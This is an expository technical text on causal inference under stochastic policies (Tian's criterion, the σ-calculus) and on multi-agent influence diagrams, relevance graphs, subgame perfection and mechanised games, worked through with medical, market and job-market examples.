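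Stability fails if the doctors use information that the analyst lacks, such as the unrecorded frailty in the patient example. It is plausible if the records contain everything the doctors went by, or if somebody randomised each action. It can also fail without hidden information, because imposing a strategy may have side effects. In Dawid and Didelez's example, a school that selects a pupil for extra home tutoring also subjects the family to new procedures and expectations, which would probably be different if the pupil had asked for the tutoring. If patients learn that a hospital treats only severe cases, some may exaggerate their symptoms. Like the two independences behind the adjustment formula, stability cannot be tested with data from the ordinary regime alone.

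The method also requires positivity, which means that any history that could occur under the new strategy must sometimes occur in the data. The adjustment formula similarly required both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity.

### Tian's criterion for hidden causes

If unrecorded variables influence both the actions and the outcome, the g-formula still holds once it includes those variables, but then it contains probabilities that nobody can estimate. Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, which first appeared in 2008, found a way to put the unknown part in a single factor. As long as the policy uses only recorded variables,

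P(y; σ = π) = Σ ∏ πᵢ(xᵢ | what the policy uses) × P(y, z | do(x))

where x is the set of all treatments and z the other recorded variables. The last factor contains all the hidden causes and concerns only fixed actions. Complete algorithms for the effects of fixed actions already existed, so Tian could reduce the problem of policies to one that others had solved.

Not every variable in z matters. Tian's criterion has three steps:

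1. Delete the arrows into each treatment, and draw new ones from the variables that the policy uses.
2. In the new graph, find every recorded variable, other than the treatments, from which a chain of arrows leads to Y. Call this set Z_D.
3. The policy's effect is identifiable if the data determine the joint distribution of Y and Z_D when somebody fixes all the other recorded variables.

Pearl had suggested going through conditional effects of the form P(y | do(x), z). Tian showed that identifying those is sufficient but not necessary.

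The criterion also explains why policies can be harder to evaluate than fixed plans. Suppose recovery depends only on a second treatment, with 70% of patients recovering with it and 50% without it. Half the patients received the first treatment, and 80% of them improved, compared with 40% of the rest. Patients' unrecorded general health may have affected both who received the first treatment and who improved.

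The fixed plan of giving everybody both treatments leads to 70% recovery, whatever the role of general health. A conditional policy instead gives everybody the first treatment and reserves the second for those who do not improve. If the first treatment explains the whole difference in improvement, 80% will improve and 54% will recover. If health explains all of it, only 60% will improve and 58% will recover. The records fit both explanations. The policy creates an arrow from improvement to the second treatment, so recovery now depends on the first treatment's unknown effect on improvement.

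### The σ-calculus

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), which first appeared in 1994, Pearl justified the rules of the do-calculus by treating do(x) as replacing a variable's mechanism with the constant x. A policy replaces the mechanism with another mechanism, and the do-calculus has no rules specific to this case. Correa and Bareinboim (2019) gave such rules in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, published at AAAI in 2020.

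In the main example of the 2020 calculus, the authorities want to cut smoking among people under 21 by 90%. The intervention do(X = 0) would describe a society without cigarettes, which no realistic law would bring about. The variables are smoking X, lung cancer Y, age W, and a set Z of risk factors for smoking, such as peer pressure. The original arrows are W → Z, W → Y, Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Under the new law, smoking also depends directly on age, so the policy adds the arrow W → X, which a hard intervention could not do because it only removes arrows.

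A second difference from the do-operator is that conditioning on X = x matters after a policy. It makes no difference after do(X = x), because everybody then has X = x. When doctors treat only severe cases, 50% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones do, so the treatment looks worse than it did in the original data, even though this is the best policy in the table. Treating everybody would instead give a recovery rate of 55%, and treating nobody 45%. The two pairs of figures would agree if a coin decided each patient's treatment, which is why randomised trials work.

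The σ-calculus therefore records the regime and the observed value separately. Here G_σ is the graph under a given regime, and σ_Z and σ′_Z are any two regimes for the variables Z. Other interventions σ_X may be in force throughout. In the rules, T, W, Y and Z are any disjoint sets of variables.

- **Rule 1, adding or removing an observation.** P(y | w, t; σ_X) = P(y | w; σ_X) if W d-separates T from Y in G_σ.
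- **Rule 2, changing the regime when Z is observed.** P(y | z, w; σ_X, σ_Z) = P(y | z, w; σ_X, σ′_Z) if W d-separates Z from Y after the modeller deletes all arrows out of Z. This must hold in the graphs of both regimes.
- **Rule 3, changing the regime when Z is not observed.** P(y | w; σ_X, σ_Z) = P(y | w; σ_X, σ′_Z) if W d-separates Z from Y after the modeller deletes the arrows into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. Again this must hold in both graphs.

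Correa and Bareinboim prove rules 2 and 3 by adding a node that switches between σ_Z and σ′_Z. The condition in rule 2 ensures that Y is independent of this node given Z and W, and the condition in rule 3 ensures that Y is independent of it given W alone. Dawid had used the same two independence statements to define the absence of confounding and the absence of an effect, but only for the regimes "idle" and "set to x", whereas here they apply to any two regimes. If every regime is either idle or atomic, the σ-calculus reduces to the do-calculus.

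The smoking law gives a short derivation. Let π(x | z, w) be the new distribution of smoking, which for people under 21 is one tenth of the old probability of smoking given z. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(y; σ_X = π) = Σ P(y | x, z, w; σ_X) × P(x | z, w; σ_X) × P(z, w; σ_X)

The sum runs over x, z and w. Each factor then simplifies:

1. Without the arrow out of X, every path from X to Y passes through risk factors or age, and knowing both blocks them all. This is true in the old graph and in the new one, so by rule 2 the first factor equals P(y | x, z, w).
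2. The middle factor is π(x | z, w) by definition.
3. Without the arrows into X, the only way from smoking to risk factors or age runs through lung cancer, which is an unobserved collider. By rule 3 the last factor equals P(z, w).

The result is

P(y; σ_X = π) = Σ P(y | x, z, w) × π(x | z, w) × P(z, w)

and the data or the law supply every term. Under the old regime, an analyst could estimate the effect of smoking by adjusting for the risk factors alone. Under the law, age influences smoking directly as well as cancer, so the rates P(y | x, z) in the old data no longer apply and the analyst must include age. A policy can thus create confounding that the original system did not have.

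Checking only one of the two graphs leads to errors. In 1995, Pearl and Robins studied a two-stage plan in which the second treatment could depend on an interim observation, and *Causality* counted the plan's effect as identifiable. Tian's criterion implied that it was not. Correa and Bareinboim confirmed this by constructing two models that have the same graph and produce the same data but give different results under the plan. The original argument was wrong because it left out the arrow that the plan adds to the graph.

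### What is known about completeness

In their first paper on the calculus, Correa and Bareinboim proved that the rules never lead to a false conclusion, but not that they lead to every true one. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) proved that they do for a broader problem, in which the data may come from several populations and from experiments that imposed policies.

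Suppose a hospital plans a new protocol for two successive treatments, in which the second depends on whether the patient has developed a secondary condition. Another hospital randomised the first treatment, but its patients differ from the first hospital's in what determines their survival. A third hospital ran a different protocol, and its patients differ from the first hospital's in how the secondary condition arises. Neither study is enough on its own to evaluate the new protocol, but the analyst can do so by taking the frequency of the secondary condition from the randomised study, survival from the other study, and the treatment probabilities from the new protocol itself.

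The paper's central theorem splits the effect of any policy into the policy's probabilities and a distribution under fixed actions, as Tian had done. The effect can be calculated from the available data if and only if the distribution under fixed actions can. With a single population and purely observational data, this condition is Tian's criterion, which he had conjectured to be necessary as well as sufficient. So when the σ-calculus yields no formula, no other method will find one without assumptions beyond the graph, such as the form of the equations.

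Two later papers build on this framework. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) defines interventions by the same four kinds of regime, and *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) restates σ-regimes for single individuals. The second also lists newer kinds of soft intervention, several of which adjust existing practice instead of replacing it. One of these, the incremental propensity-score intervention, multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by the same factor. Doubling the odds in the patient example would raise the share treated from 80% to 89% among the severe and from 20% to 33% among the mild, and overall recovery from 56% to 56.7%. The gain is small, but such a policy avoids the positivity problem. If doctors already treated every severe patient, doubling the odds would change nothing for them, so the analyst would not need to know how severe patients fare untreated.

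Other recent work concerns estimation from limited data. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) develops Bayesian estimates of the effects of stochastic policies and applies them to statin prescribing and LDL cholesterol.

### Choosing the policy

These methods evaluate a policy that has already been specified. Dawid and Didelez describe the value of σ as determined externally, before any observations. The backward calculation can also find the best strategy by taking the action with the highest expected outcome at each decision, but this search happens outside the graph. In an example from Dawid, a person with a headache is deciding whether to take two aspirin. The model contains a distribution for how long the headache will last under each choice. The person compares the two distributions and picks an action, but the model doesn't represent the comparison.

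Because σ_X has no parents, the model cannot predict that a policy will change in response to circumstances. With the better version of the drug, for example, 90% of treated mild patients recover. If σ_X is "treat only the severe", predicted recovery stays at 60%, although treating everybody would now give 70%. A hospital that reviewed its results would probably switch to treating everybody.

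## Which decision rules depend on which: relevance graphs and subgames, 2003 to 2021

A hospital that reviews its results may change its prescribing rule when the drug changes. A player in a game must also take account of the other players' rules. The computation needed to search directly for a Nash equilibrium rises steeply with the number of decisions. Koller and Milch wanted to reduce this computation by working out which other rules a player needs to know to choose its own. Their method adds a parent to a decision node, much as Pearl and Dawid had done to represent interventions. They presented it at conferences in 2001 and published the journal version in 2003.

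### An entry game

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The incumbent sees what the entrant does. If the entrant enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | – | 0 | 2 |
| enters | accommodates | 1 | 1 |
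| enters | fights | −1 | −1 |

The game graph has the entrant's decision D1, the incumbent's decision D2 and the utilities U1 and U2. An information edge runs from D1 to D2, and both decisions have arrows to both utilities. The graph contains D2 even when the entrant stays out, so we let both of the incumbent's options give utilities (0, 2) in that case.

The entrant's best rule depends on the incumbent's. If the incumbent would fight with probability q, entering is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, which is better than staying out only if q is below one half. The incumbent can choose its best rule without knowing the entrant's, because it sees whether the entrant came in before it decides. Accommodating an entrant is worth 1 to the incumbent and fighting is worth −1, however likely entry was.

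### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if a player needs to consider the rule at the first to optimize the rule at the second. In the 2001 version, the rule at D′ is relevant to the rule at D if there are two policy profiles that differ only at D′, and some rule for D is optimal under one but not the other. A rule for D is optimal under a profile if no other rule for D would give the agent more expected utility with all the other rules held fixed.

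Taken literally, this definition makes the entrant's rule relevant to the incumbent's. If the entrant always stays out, "fight" is an optimal rule for the incumbent, because it never has to carry it out. If the entrant always enters, "fight" is not optimal. The later definition therefore adds a condition about observations that never occur. The rule at D′ is relevant to the rule at D if there are profiles π and π′ and a rule δ for D such that:

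1. δ is optimal under π.
2. π′ differs from π only at D′.
3. No rule that agrees with δ on every observation with positive probability under π is optimal under π′.

Let π be a profile in which the entrant stays out, and π′ one in which it enters. The incumbent can keep its response to "stays out" and change its response to "enters" from fighting to accommodating. The new rule matches the old one on the only observation that occurs under π, and it is optimal under π′. The third condition therefore fails, so the entrant's rule is not relevant. Hammond and colleagues print π′ instead of π in this condition, but that would make the entrant's rule relevant, and the definition would give a different result from the graphical test.

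### The added parent

The test needs only the graph, without any probabilities or payoffs. To find out whether the rule at D′ is relevant to the rule at D:

1. Give D′ an extra parent, Π_D′, whose value is the decision rule at D′.
2. List the utility variables that belong to the agent who decides at D and lie downstream of D.
3. Check whether Π_D′ is d-connected to any of them, given D and everything the agent observes there. If it is, the rule at D′ is relevant.

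Koller and Milch took the extra parent from a 1990 paper on Bayesian networks by Geiger, Verma and Pearl, published three years before Pearl's switch variables. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know which conditional distributions in a network can affect the answer to a given question. They gave a variable a "dummy" parent whose values are the variable's possible conditional distributions, then checked whether this parent was d-connected to the quantity in question. Dawid's parameter nodes have the same form. The method applies directly to games because a decision rule is also a conditional distribution.

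In the entry game, the path Π_D2 → D2 → U1 is open when the entrant knows only its own decision, so the incumbent's rule is relevant to the entrant's. The entrant's rule is not relevant to the incumbent's, because every path from Π_D1 to U2 passes through D1 as the middle of a chain and is blocked when the incumbent observes D1.

The test is sound, meaning that if it finds no open path, the rule at D′ is irrelevant to the rule at D. Suppose the agent observes *pa* at D. Its best option is then the value d that maximizes

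Σ_u u × P(u | D = d, observations = *pa*)

where u is the agent's total utility from the variables downstream of D. Its other utilities don't matter, because the decision cannot change them. The rules at other decisions affect this sum only through the conditional probabilities. If D and the observations d-separate Π_D′ from the downstream utilities, these probabilities are the same for every rule at D′, and so is the best option.

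Completeness guarantees only that if the test finds an open path, the rule at D′ is relevant in at least one game with the same graph. Koller and Milch prove this by constructing such a game, choosing probabilities and payoffs that make the influence along the path matter. Other games with the same graph may lack the dependence. For example, if a price war paid the entrant 0.5 instead of −1, the entrant should enter whatever the incumbent would do. The path Π_D2 → D2 → U1 would still be open, but the incumbent's rule would no longer be relevant, a difference that no test based only on the graph can detect.

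### Seeing an action without knowing the rule

In the entry game, the incumbent can ignore the entrant's rule because it sees the entrant's action. Koller and Milch use a set of two-player games to show that seeing another player's action is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to ignore that player's rule. In the table, Ann makes the first decision and Ben the second.

| Game | Is Ann's rule relevant to Ben's? | Is Ben's rule relevant to Ann's? |
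|---|---|---|
| Ben sees Ann's action, and both care about both actions | no | yes |
| Ben sees only a chance event that Ann's action influences, and both care about that event and Ben's action | no | yes |
| Neither sees the other's action, and both care about both | yes | yes |
| Neither sees the other's action, and Ann's payoff does not depend on Ben's | yes | no |
| Ann sees a card and bets, Ben sees only her bet, and both care about the card and both bets | yes | yes |

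Bob's decision whether to call a tree doctor belongs in the second row. He can see whether the tree is sick, and Alice's poison affects its chance of survival only through the sickness, so he does not need to know how likely she was to poison it.

The job-market game has the same structure as the card game in the last row. The firm sees whether the worker has a degree. This observation blocks every path that runs forward from D1, but it opens Π_D1 → D1 ← T → U2 because D1 is a collider on that path, as X was on F_X → X ← U → Y in the patient example. The worker's rule is therefore relevant to the firm's. The firm's rule is also relevant to the worker's, through Π_D2 → D2 → U1, so neither player can settle on a rule before the other.

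### Solving a game one rule at a time

The relevance graph collects these results. It has a node for each decision rule and an arrow from Π_D′ to Π_D whenever the rule at D′ is relevant to the rule at D. In the 2001 paper, the arrows point the other way. The entry game's relevance graph is Π_D2 → Π_D1, and the job-market game's is a cycle. A computer can derive the graph in time proportional to the square of the number of variables.

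If the relevance graph is acyclic, its arrows give an order for solving the game. In Koller and Milch's example, Alice decides whether to poison a tree, Bob decides whether to call a tree doctor, and Alice decides whether to build her patio. Bob's rule depends on neither of the others, so it comes first. Alice decides about the patio after seeing whether a doctor came, but without seeing the tree's health. What she can infer about the tree from a doctor's visit depends on when Bob would call one, so her patio rule comes second. Whether poisoning the tree is worthwhile depends on both of these rules, so her poisoning rule comes last.

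The general procedure is as follows:

1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that puts some probability on each option.
2. Pick a decision whose rule depends on no unsolved rule, and find its best rule while the others stay as they are.
3. Turn that decision into a chance node with the new rule as its distribution, and go back to step 2.

Players in a cycle have to choose their rules together. The procedure passes each such group as a single item to an ordinary game solver. The groups never form a cycle, because groups that did would count as one larger group.

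The procedure can greatly reduce the computation needed. Koller and Milch tested it on their road example, in which landowners on both sides of a road build in order from north to south. Each owner knows how suitable their own land is and sees the two plots immediately to the north. Payoffs also depend on the plots across the road and to the south, so an owner needs to know the decision rules of the neighbours opposite and to the south, but not the rule of the neighbour to the north, whose building is already visible. The relevance graph breaks into pairs of facing plots, and the procedure solves the southernmost pair first.

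Suppose every variable has three possible values. With four owners, the game tree has a manageable 6,561 end points, but standard methods use a table with one entry for every combination of deterministic rules. An owner who sees three variables faces 27 possible observations and so has 3²⁷ deterministic rules. Koller and Milch say the whole table has about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries, but their formula gives 3⁶⁰, which is nine times as many. With 34 owners, the tree would have 3⁶⁸ end points, or about 3 × 10³². Their procedure solved this game in about 1 hour and 21 minutes on the computers of 2001, and its running time grew only polynomially with the number of plots.

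These savings come from the structure of the road example. When all the rules form one cycle, as in the job-market game, the procedure runs the ordinary solver on the entire game and gains nothing from the relevance graph.

### What the players have to remember

Solving the rules one at a time ensures that no agent can gain by changing a single rule. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no agent can gain by changing several of its rules at once. Koller and Milch prove that the procedure meets this requirement if every agent has perfect recall, meaning that at each decision, the agent knows all its own earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them.

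With perfect recall, an agent's earlier rules are never relevant to its later ones, because the agent remembers what it did and what it knew at the time, which blocks every path from the earlier rule. Suppose an agent considers changing several of its rules. At the last decision affected, the original rule is still optimal because the changes to earlier rules are irrelevant there, so the agent loses nothing by restoring it. The same argument applies to each remaining change, from last to first, so the original policy is at least as good as the altered one.

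Perfect recall is a stronger assumption than the argument needs. Hammond and colleagues use a weaker condition, sufficient recall, citing Milch and Koller's *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph, restricted to that agent's own rules, has no cycle. A shopkeeper who sets the prices of two unrelated products on different days, and forgets the first price before setting the second, lacks perfect recall. The shopkeeper still has sufficient recall, because neither pricing rule is relevant to the other.

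An invented game shows what can go wrong without sufficient recall. A player writes "heads" or "tails" on a card, forgets which, and then does the same on a second card. An opponent who has seen neither card names heads or tails. The player wins if the two cards match and the opponent named the other side. Otherwise the opponent wins. The player's decision rules for the two cards are relevant to each other, so they form a cycle.

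If the player randomises separately for each card, this game has no Nash equilibrium. When the opponent is more likely to name heads, the player should write "tails" on both cards. The opponent should then always name tails. The reverse holds when the opponent is more likely to name tails. When the opponent names each side half of the time, the player should write the same side on both cards with certainty, because randomising separately risks writing different sides. The opponent should then always name that side.

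If the player could toss one coin in advance and copy the result onto both cards, an equilibrium would exist in which each side wins half the time. A policy that randomises once, over complete deterministic policies, is called a mixed policy. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies for any finite game. A set of decision rules is instead a behavioural policy, which randomises separately at each decision. Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists if every agent has sufficient recall.

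### Empty threats and subgames

The entry game has more than one Nash equilibrium. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight any entry. The entrant cannot gain by changing its policy, because entering would bring −1 instead of 0. The incumbent cannot gain either, because it receives 2 under any policy as long as the entrant stays out.

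The second equilibrium depends on the incumbent's empty threat to fight. If the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting. The relevance-graph procedure avoids this equilibrium because its starting rules give entry a positive probability. Fighting therefore lowers the incumbent's expected payoff when the procedure solves for the incumbent's rule, so "accommodate" is the only optimal response to entry. The entrant's best rule is then to enter.

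In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a general criterion for excluding empty threats, subgame perfection. A subgame consists of one point in a game tree and everything that can follow it, provided that no player who moves there might confuse a point inside the subgame with one outside it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the entry game, the part after entry is a subgame with only one decision, the incumbent's. "Fight" is not a best response there, so "stay out, fight" is not subgame perfect.

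Koller and Milch had left such refinements of Nash equilibrium for future work. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, defined subgames directly on the diagram. A subgame has to be a part of the game that players can solve without knowing the rest. A set of variables qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- For each decision in the set, the set also contains every variable whose mechanism is relevant to the rule at that decision.
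- If a directed path connects two variables in the set, the set contains all the variables on the path.

The first condition covers chance and utility variables as well as decisions. The test for chance and utility variables is the same as for decisions, except that the added parent is a parameter variable Θ_V instead of a decision rule. The second condition keeps the probabilities within the set consistent with those in the full game. Each assignment of values to the outside variables with arrows into the set gives one subgame. The subgame is feasible if some policy profile gives that combination of values a positive probability.

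In the entry game, the smallest such set with a decision in it contains only D2 and U2. Its only outside parent is D1, which gives two subgames. In the subgame after entry, fighting is worse for the incumbent than accommodating. In the subgame where the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 either way.

In the extended version of 2023, Hammond and colleagues call a policy profile subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every feasible subgame. They prove that such a profile exists in behavioural policies when all agents have sufficient recall. The proof works backwards through the subgames, finding an equilibrium in each. If any agent lacks sufficient recall, there may be no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies.

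In their 2021 example, two self-driving taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for passengers. The game has three Nash equilibria in deterministic policies, and only one is subgame perfect. In one of the others, the second taxi would follow the first to the expensive hotel, even though it would earn 2 there and 3 at the cheap hotel.

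### More subgames than in the game tree

A game tree represents what a player doesn't know by grouping the points the player cannot tell apart. A subgame cannot split such a group, even if the missing information doesn't affect the player's decision. An influence diagram also shows which variables each player's payoff depends on, so it can reveal that the information is irrelevant.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference by changing the job-market game. The firm now has a vacancy for which only education matters, so its utility depends on the worker's degree and the job offer, but not on temperament. The game tree keeps its shape. The firm still cannot distinguish a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, and these possibilities lie on branches that separate at the start. Any subgame containing the firm's decision must include both branches, so it must be the whole tree.

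The diagram no longer has an arrow from T to U2, so there is no longer an open path from the worker's rule to the firm's utility. The firm's decision and utility now form a subgame on their own for each value of D1. In total, Hammond and colleagues find three sets of variables that are smaller than the whole game, each of which yields two subgames.

The additional subgames can exclude equilibria that are subgame perfect in the tree. Suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else and loses 1 by rejecting a graduate. The worker's payoffs are as before. In one profile, nobody goes to university and the firm hires nobody. The worker cannot gain by getting a degree, which would reduce the worker's payoff by 1 or 2 and bring no job. The firm cannot gain by hiring people without degrees. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and since the tree has no proper subgames,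 it is also subgame perfect there.

But the firm's policy of rejecting graduates is an empty threat, because the firm would gain 3 by hiring a graduate and lose 1 by rejecting one. The policy is not optimal in the subgame where D1 is fixed at "go", so the profile is not subgame perfect in the diagram. In the remaining profile, the firm hires only graduates and every worker goes to university.

The same reasoning would be wrong in the original game, where the worker's rule is relevant to the firm's. Any subgame that includes the firm's decision must therefore also include the worker's.

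In general, every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the equivalent diagram, but the diagram may have others. Hammond and colleagues give a game whose diagram has four proper subgames while its tree has none. Some of these four leave out a later decision, because an earlier player can choose well without knowing the decision rule used there. A profile that is subgame perfect in the diagram is therefore also subgame perfect in the tree, but the converse does not always hold.

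This advantage is smaller than it may seem, because game theorists have other ways to exclude empty threats in trees. One is trembling-hand perfection, which requires a profile to be the limit of equilibria in games where every player makes small mistakes. If workers occasionally went to university by mistake, the firm would lose by rejecting them, so this criterion also excludes the no-hiring equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues prove that the criterion gives the same results in trees and diagrams.

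Trembling-hand perfection can also rule out equilibria that subgame perfection allows. In an example from the 2023 paper, one warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly, and another sees its speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages. In one subgame perfect equilibrium, the second robot patrols only if the first moves quickly, and the first moves slowly, which is optimal because its expected payoff is 2 at either speed. But if the second robot errs with a small probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, the first robot's expected payoff is 2 + 2ε for moving quickly and 2 − ε′ for moving slowly, so this equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect.

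Koller and Milch acknowledge that trees are more natural than diagrams for asymmetric games, where the available decisions depend on what has happened. They also note that a naive diagram of such a game can be exponentially larger than its tree. The entry game is a small example, because its diagram needs payoffs for a response to an entrant who stayed out.

A relevance graph over decisions also omits other things the rules depend on, such as payoffs. Suppose the incumbent's payoff from a price war were 1.5 instead of −1. Its best response to entry would then be to fight rather than accommodate, so the entrant should stay out. The extended test of 2021 detects that the incumbent's rule depends on its payoffs, through the path Θ_U2 → U2. But the relevance graph in that paper, like the one from 2001, has nodes only for decisions, so it does not show this dependence.

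## Giving decision rules causes of their own: mechanised games, 2022 to 2023

When the better version of the drug arrives, doctors have a reason to change their prescribing rule. To represent this, a graph needs a node for the rule, a node for the recovery rates and an arrow between them. Dawid's parameter nodes can represent the rule and the rates, but he did not develop the arrow. The relevance graphs of 2001 to 2021 had arrows between decision rules but no nodes for probabilities or payoffs. Hammond and colleagues combined the two ideas in a paper submitted in March 2022 and published in April 2023. They call the result a mechanised game.

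### Building the graph

The modeller starts from an ordinary game graph, whose nodes are the object-level variables, and extends it in three steps:

1. Give each decision D a new parent Π_D, whose value is the decision rule at D.
2. Give every other variable V a new parent Θ_V, whose value is the conditional distribution of V given its ordinary parents. This includes the utility variables, so Θ_U is in effect an agent's payoff table.
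3. Draw arrows into each Π_D from the other mechanism variables that the agent takes into account when choosing that rule.

The first two steps yield roughly what Dawid had, with a separate parent for each variable and no arrows between these parents. Hammond and colleagues call this the independent mechanised graph, and later work such as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) keeps the term. The third step is new, and in the patient example it adds the arrow Θ_Y → Π_X from the recovery rates to the prescribing rule.

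The arrows added in step 3 point only to decision rules, never to parameter variables, so the game's probabilities and payoffs are fixed from outside and only the agents' rules can respond to changes. To model a regulator that adjusts payoffs in response to what firms do, the modeller would have to add the regulator as another agent with its own decision.

Once every mechanism variable has a value, the probability of any combination of object-level values is

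P(v | m) = ∏ P(v | parents of V, m_V)

where the product is over all object-level variables V, and m_V is the value of V's own mechanism. This is the same product as for an ordinary game with a chosen policy profile. Mechanising a game therefore leaves the behaviour of the object-level variables under any given rules unchanged, and adds an account of how the agents come to have those rules.

Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the values of the parameter variables. Game theorists call this a common prior. In the job-market game, the firm knows that half of all workers are hard-working, and the worker knows what the firm gains or loses by each decision. Hammond and colleagues accept that the assumption could be relaxed, but leave the resulting complications aside. If the firm is unsure whether the share of hard workers is a half or a quarter, the modeller can still use the format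 by making the share a chance variable. The worker and the firm must then agree on how likely each share is.

### Rationality relations

The arrows into Π_D show which mechanisms the decision rule may depend on. Each decision D also has a rationality relation r_D, which specifies how the rule depends on them. For each setting of those mechanisms, r_D lists the rules the agent may choose, and it must list at least one.

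The main example is the best-response relation. For a decision D that belongs to agent *i*,

π_D ∈ r_D(other mechanisms) if and only if π_D maximizes Σ E[U] over all possible rules at D

where the sum is over agent *i*'s utility variables and every other mechanism stays fixed. Although the formula mentions utilities, which are object-level variables, their expected values depend only on the mechanisms.

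A function would have to return a single rule, but agents are often indifferent between several. Suppose every worker in the job-market game goes to university. The firm should hire graduates, but it never meets anybody without a degree, so every probability of hiring such a person is equally good, and the relation contains all of these rules.

A modeller could get a function by adding a rule for breaking ties, but this would change the solutions of the game. If the firm hired whenever it was indifferent, it would hire people without degrees too, so workers would have no reason to study and "everybody goes to university" could not be part of an equilibrium. It could be part of one if the firm instead rejected people whenever it was indifferent.

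Relations can also describe agents who do not optimize. Hammond and colleagues mention agents who accept any rule within a margin ε of the best one, agents who act at random and agents who minimize their own utility. A relation stricter than best response requires the rule to be a best response in every subgame that contains the decision. If all agents have sufficient recall, this relation yields the subgame-perfect equilibria.

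A policy profile that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome of the game. Under the best-response relation, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria if each agent has only one decision. If agents have several decisions, the two sets can differ, because the relation compares rules for one decision at a time.

In one example, a forgetful player wins if two cards match and an opponent names the other side. If the player randomises separately for each card, the game has no Nash equilibrium, but it has a rational outcome in which separate fair coin flips decide each card and the opponent's call. Changing the rule for one card gains nothing, because the other card still matches it only half the time. The player wins a quarter of the games in this outcome, but would win half by changing both rules to "always heads".

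### Which arrows matter

In principle, each decision rule could depend on every other mechanism in the game, with an arrow for each dependence. Many of these arrows are unnecessary, and the rationality relation determines which. Hammond and colleagues call M_V relevant to Π_D under a given relation if changing M_V alone can change the set of decision rules that the relation allows for D. If it can't, the modeller can delete the arrow from M_V to Π_D. The mechanism variables and the remaining arrows form a relevance graph, which has nodes for payoffs and probabilities as well as decision rules.

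To turn this definition into a test, the modeller has to work out which probabilities the relation depends on. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, does this for best responses by writing out the agent's expected utility. Let *o* stand for what the agent observes at D, and U for the sum of its utilities downstream of D. Then

E[U] = Σ_o P(o) × Σ_d π_D(d | o) × E[U | d, o]

A rule maximizes this sum if it picks a best option for each observation with positive probability. It can prescribe anything for an observation with probability zero. The set of best responses therefore depends on the value of each option given the observation, and on which observations have positive probability.

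The test has a part for each. It uses the independent mechanised graph, which is always acyclic, so d-separation works as usual. If at least one of the agent's utilities lies downstream of D, then M_V is relevant to Π_D under the best-response relation if at least one of these holds:

- M_V is d-connected to one of those utilities, given D and everything the agent observes there.
- M_V is d-connected to something the agent observes at D, given nothing.

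The first condition is the test for strategic relevance. The second adds the mechanism of every variable that the agent observes or that is upstream of an observation, because these mechanisms affect how often each decision context arises.

Fox proves that the test never drops an arrow that matters, and that every arrow it keeps matters for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. For the second condition, he constructs a case in which an observation never occurs under one setting of M_V but sometimes occurs under another. A rule that picks a bad action after that observation is a best response under the first setting but not under the second.

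In the entry game, the entrant's rule is not strategically relevant to the incumbent's, but it is relevant under the best-response relation, because "fight" is a best response only if the entrant always stays out. The relevance graph for best responses is therefore a cycle, and the incumbent's empty threat to fight is part of one of the rational outcomes.

An agent that maximizes exactly is affected only by whether an observation can occur, but one that accepts any rule within some margin of the best is also affected by how likely the observation is. If the entrant comes in with probability *p*, fighting lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2*p* compared with accommodating. An incumbent that accepts any rule within 0.1 of the best may therefore fight if *p* is at most 5%.

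The same approach works for many other relations. The modeller looks for the smallest set of probabilities that determines which rules the relation allows, then uses the dummy-parent test of Geiger and colleagues to find the mechanisms that can affect those probabilities. If an agent always acts at random, the modeller needs no probabilities to determine its decision rule, so the rule has no incoming arrows.

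### The job-market graph, arrow by arrow

The job-market game has five mechanism variables. Θ_T is the share of hard-working people, Π_D1 is the worker's decision rule, Π_D2 is the firm's decision rule, and Θ_U1 and Θ_U2 are the worker's and the firm's payoff tables. Each has an arrow to its own object-level variable. Each decision rule could also have arrows from the other four mechanism variables, so there are eight possible arrows between mechanism variables.

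| Arrow | Strategically relevant? | Relevant under best responses? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θ_U1 → Π_D1 | yes | yes | The worker's payoffs include the cost of a degree and the value of a job. |
| Π_D2 → Π_D1 | yes | yes | Whether a degree pays depends on whom the firm hires. |
| Θ_T → Π_D1 | no | yes | The worker knows their own temperament, but the share determines which temperaments occur. |
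| Θ_U2 → Π_D1 | no | no | The firm's payoffs affect the worker only through the firm's rule. |
| Θ_U2 → Π_D2 | yes | yes | The firm's payoffs determine which workers are worth hiring. |
| Π_D1 → Π_D2 | yes | yes | What a degree reveals depends on who gets one. |
| Θ_T → Π_D2 | yes | yes | The share affects how likely an applicant is to be hard-working. |
| Θ_U1 → Π_D2 | no | no | The worker's payoffs affect the firm only through the worker's rule. |

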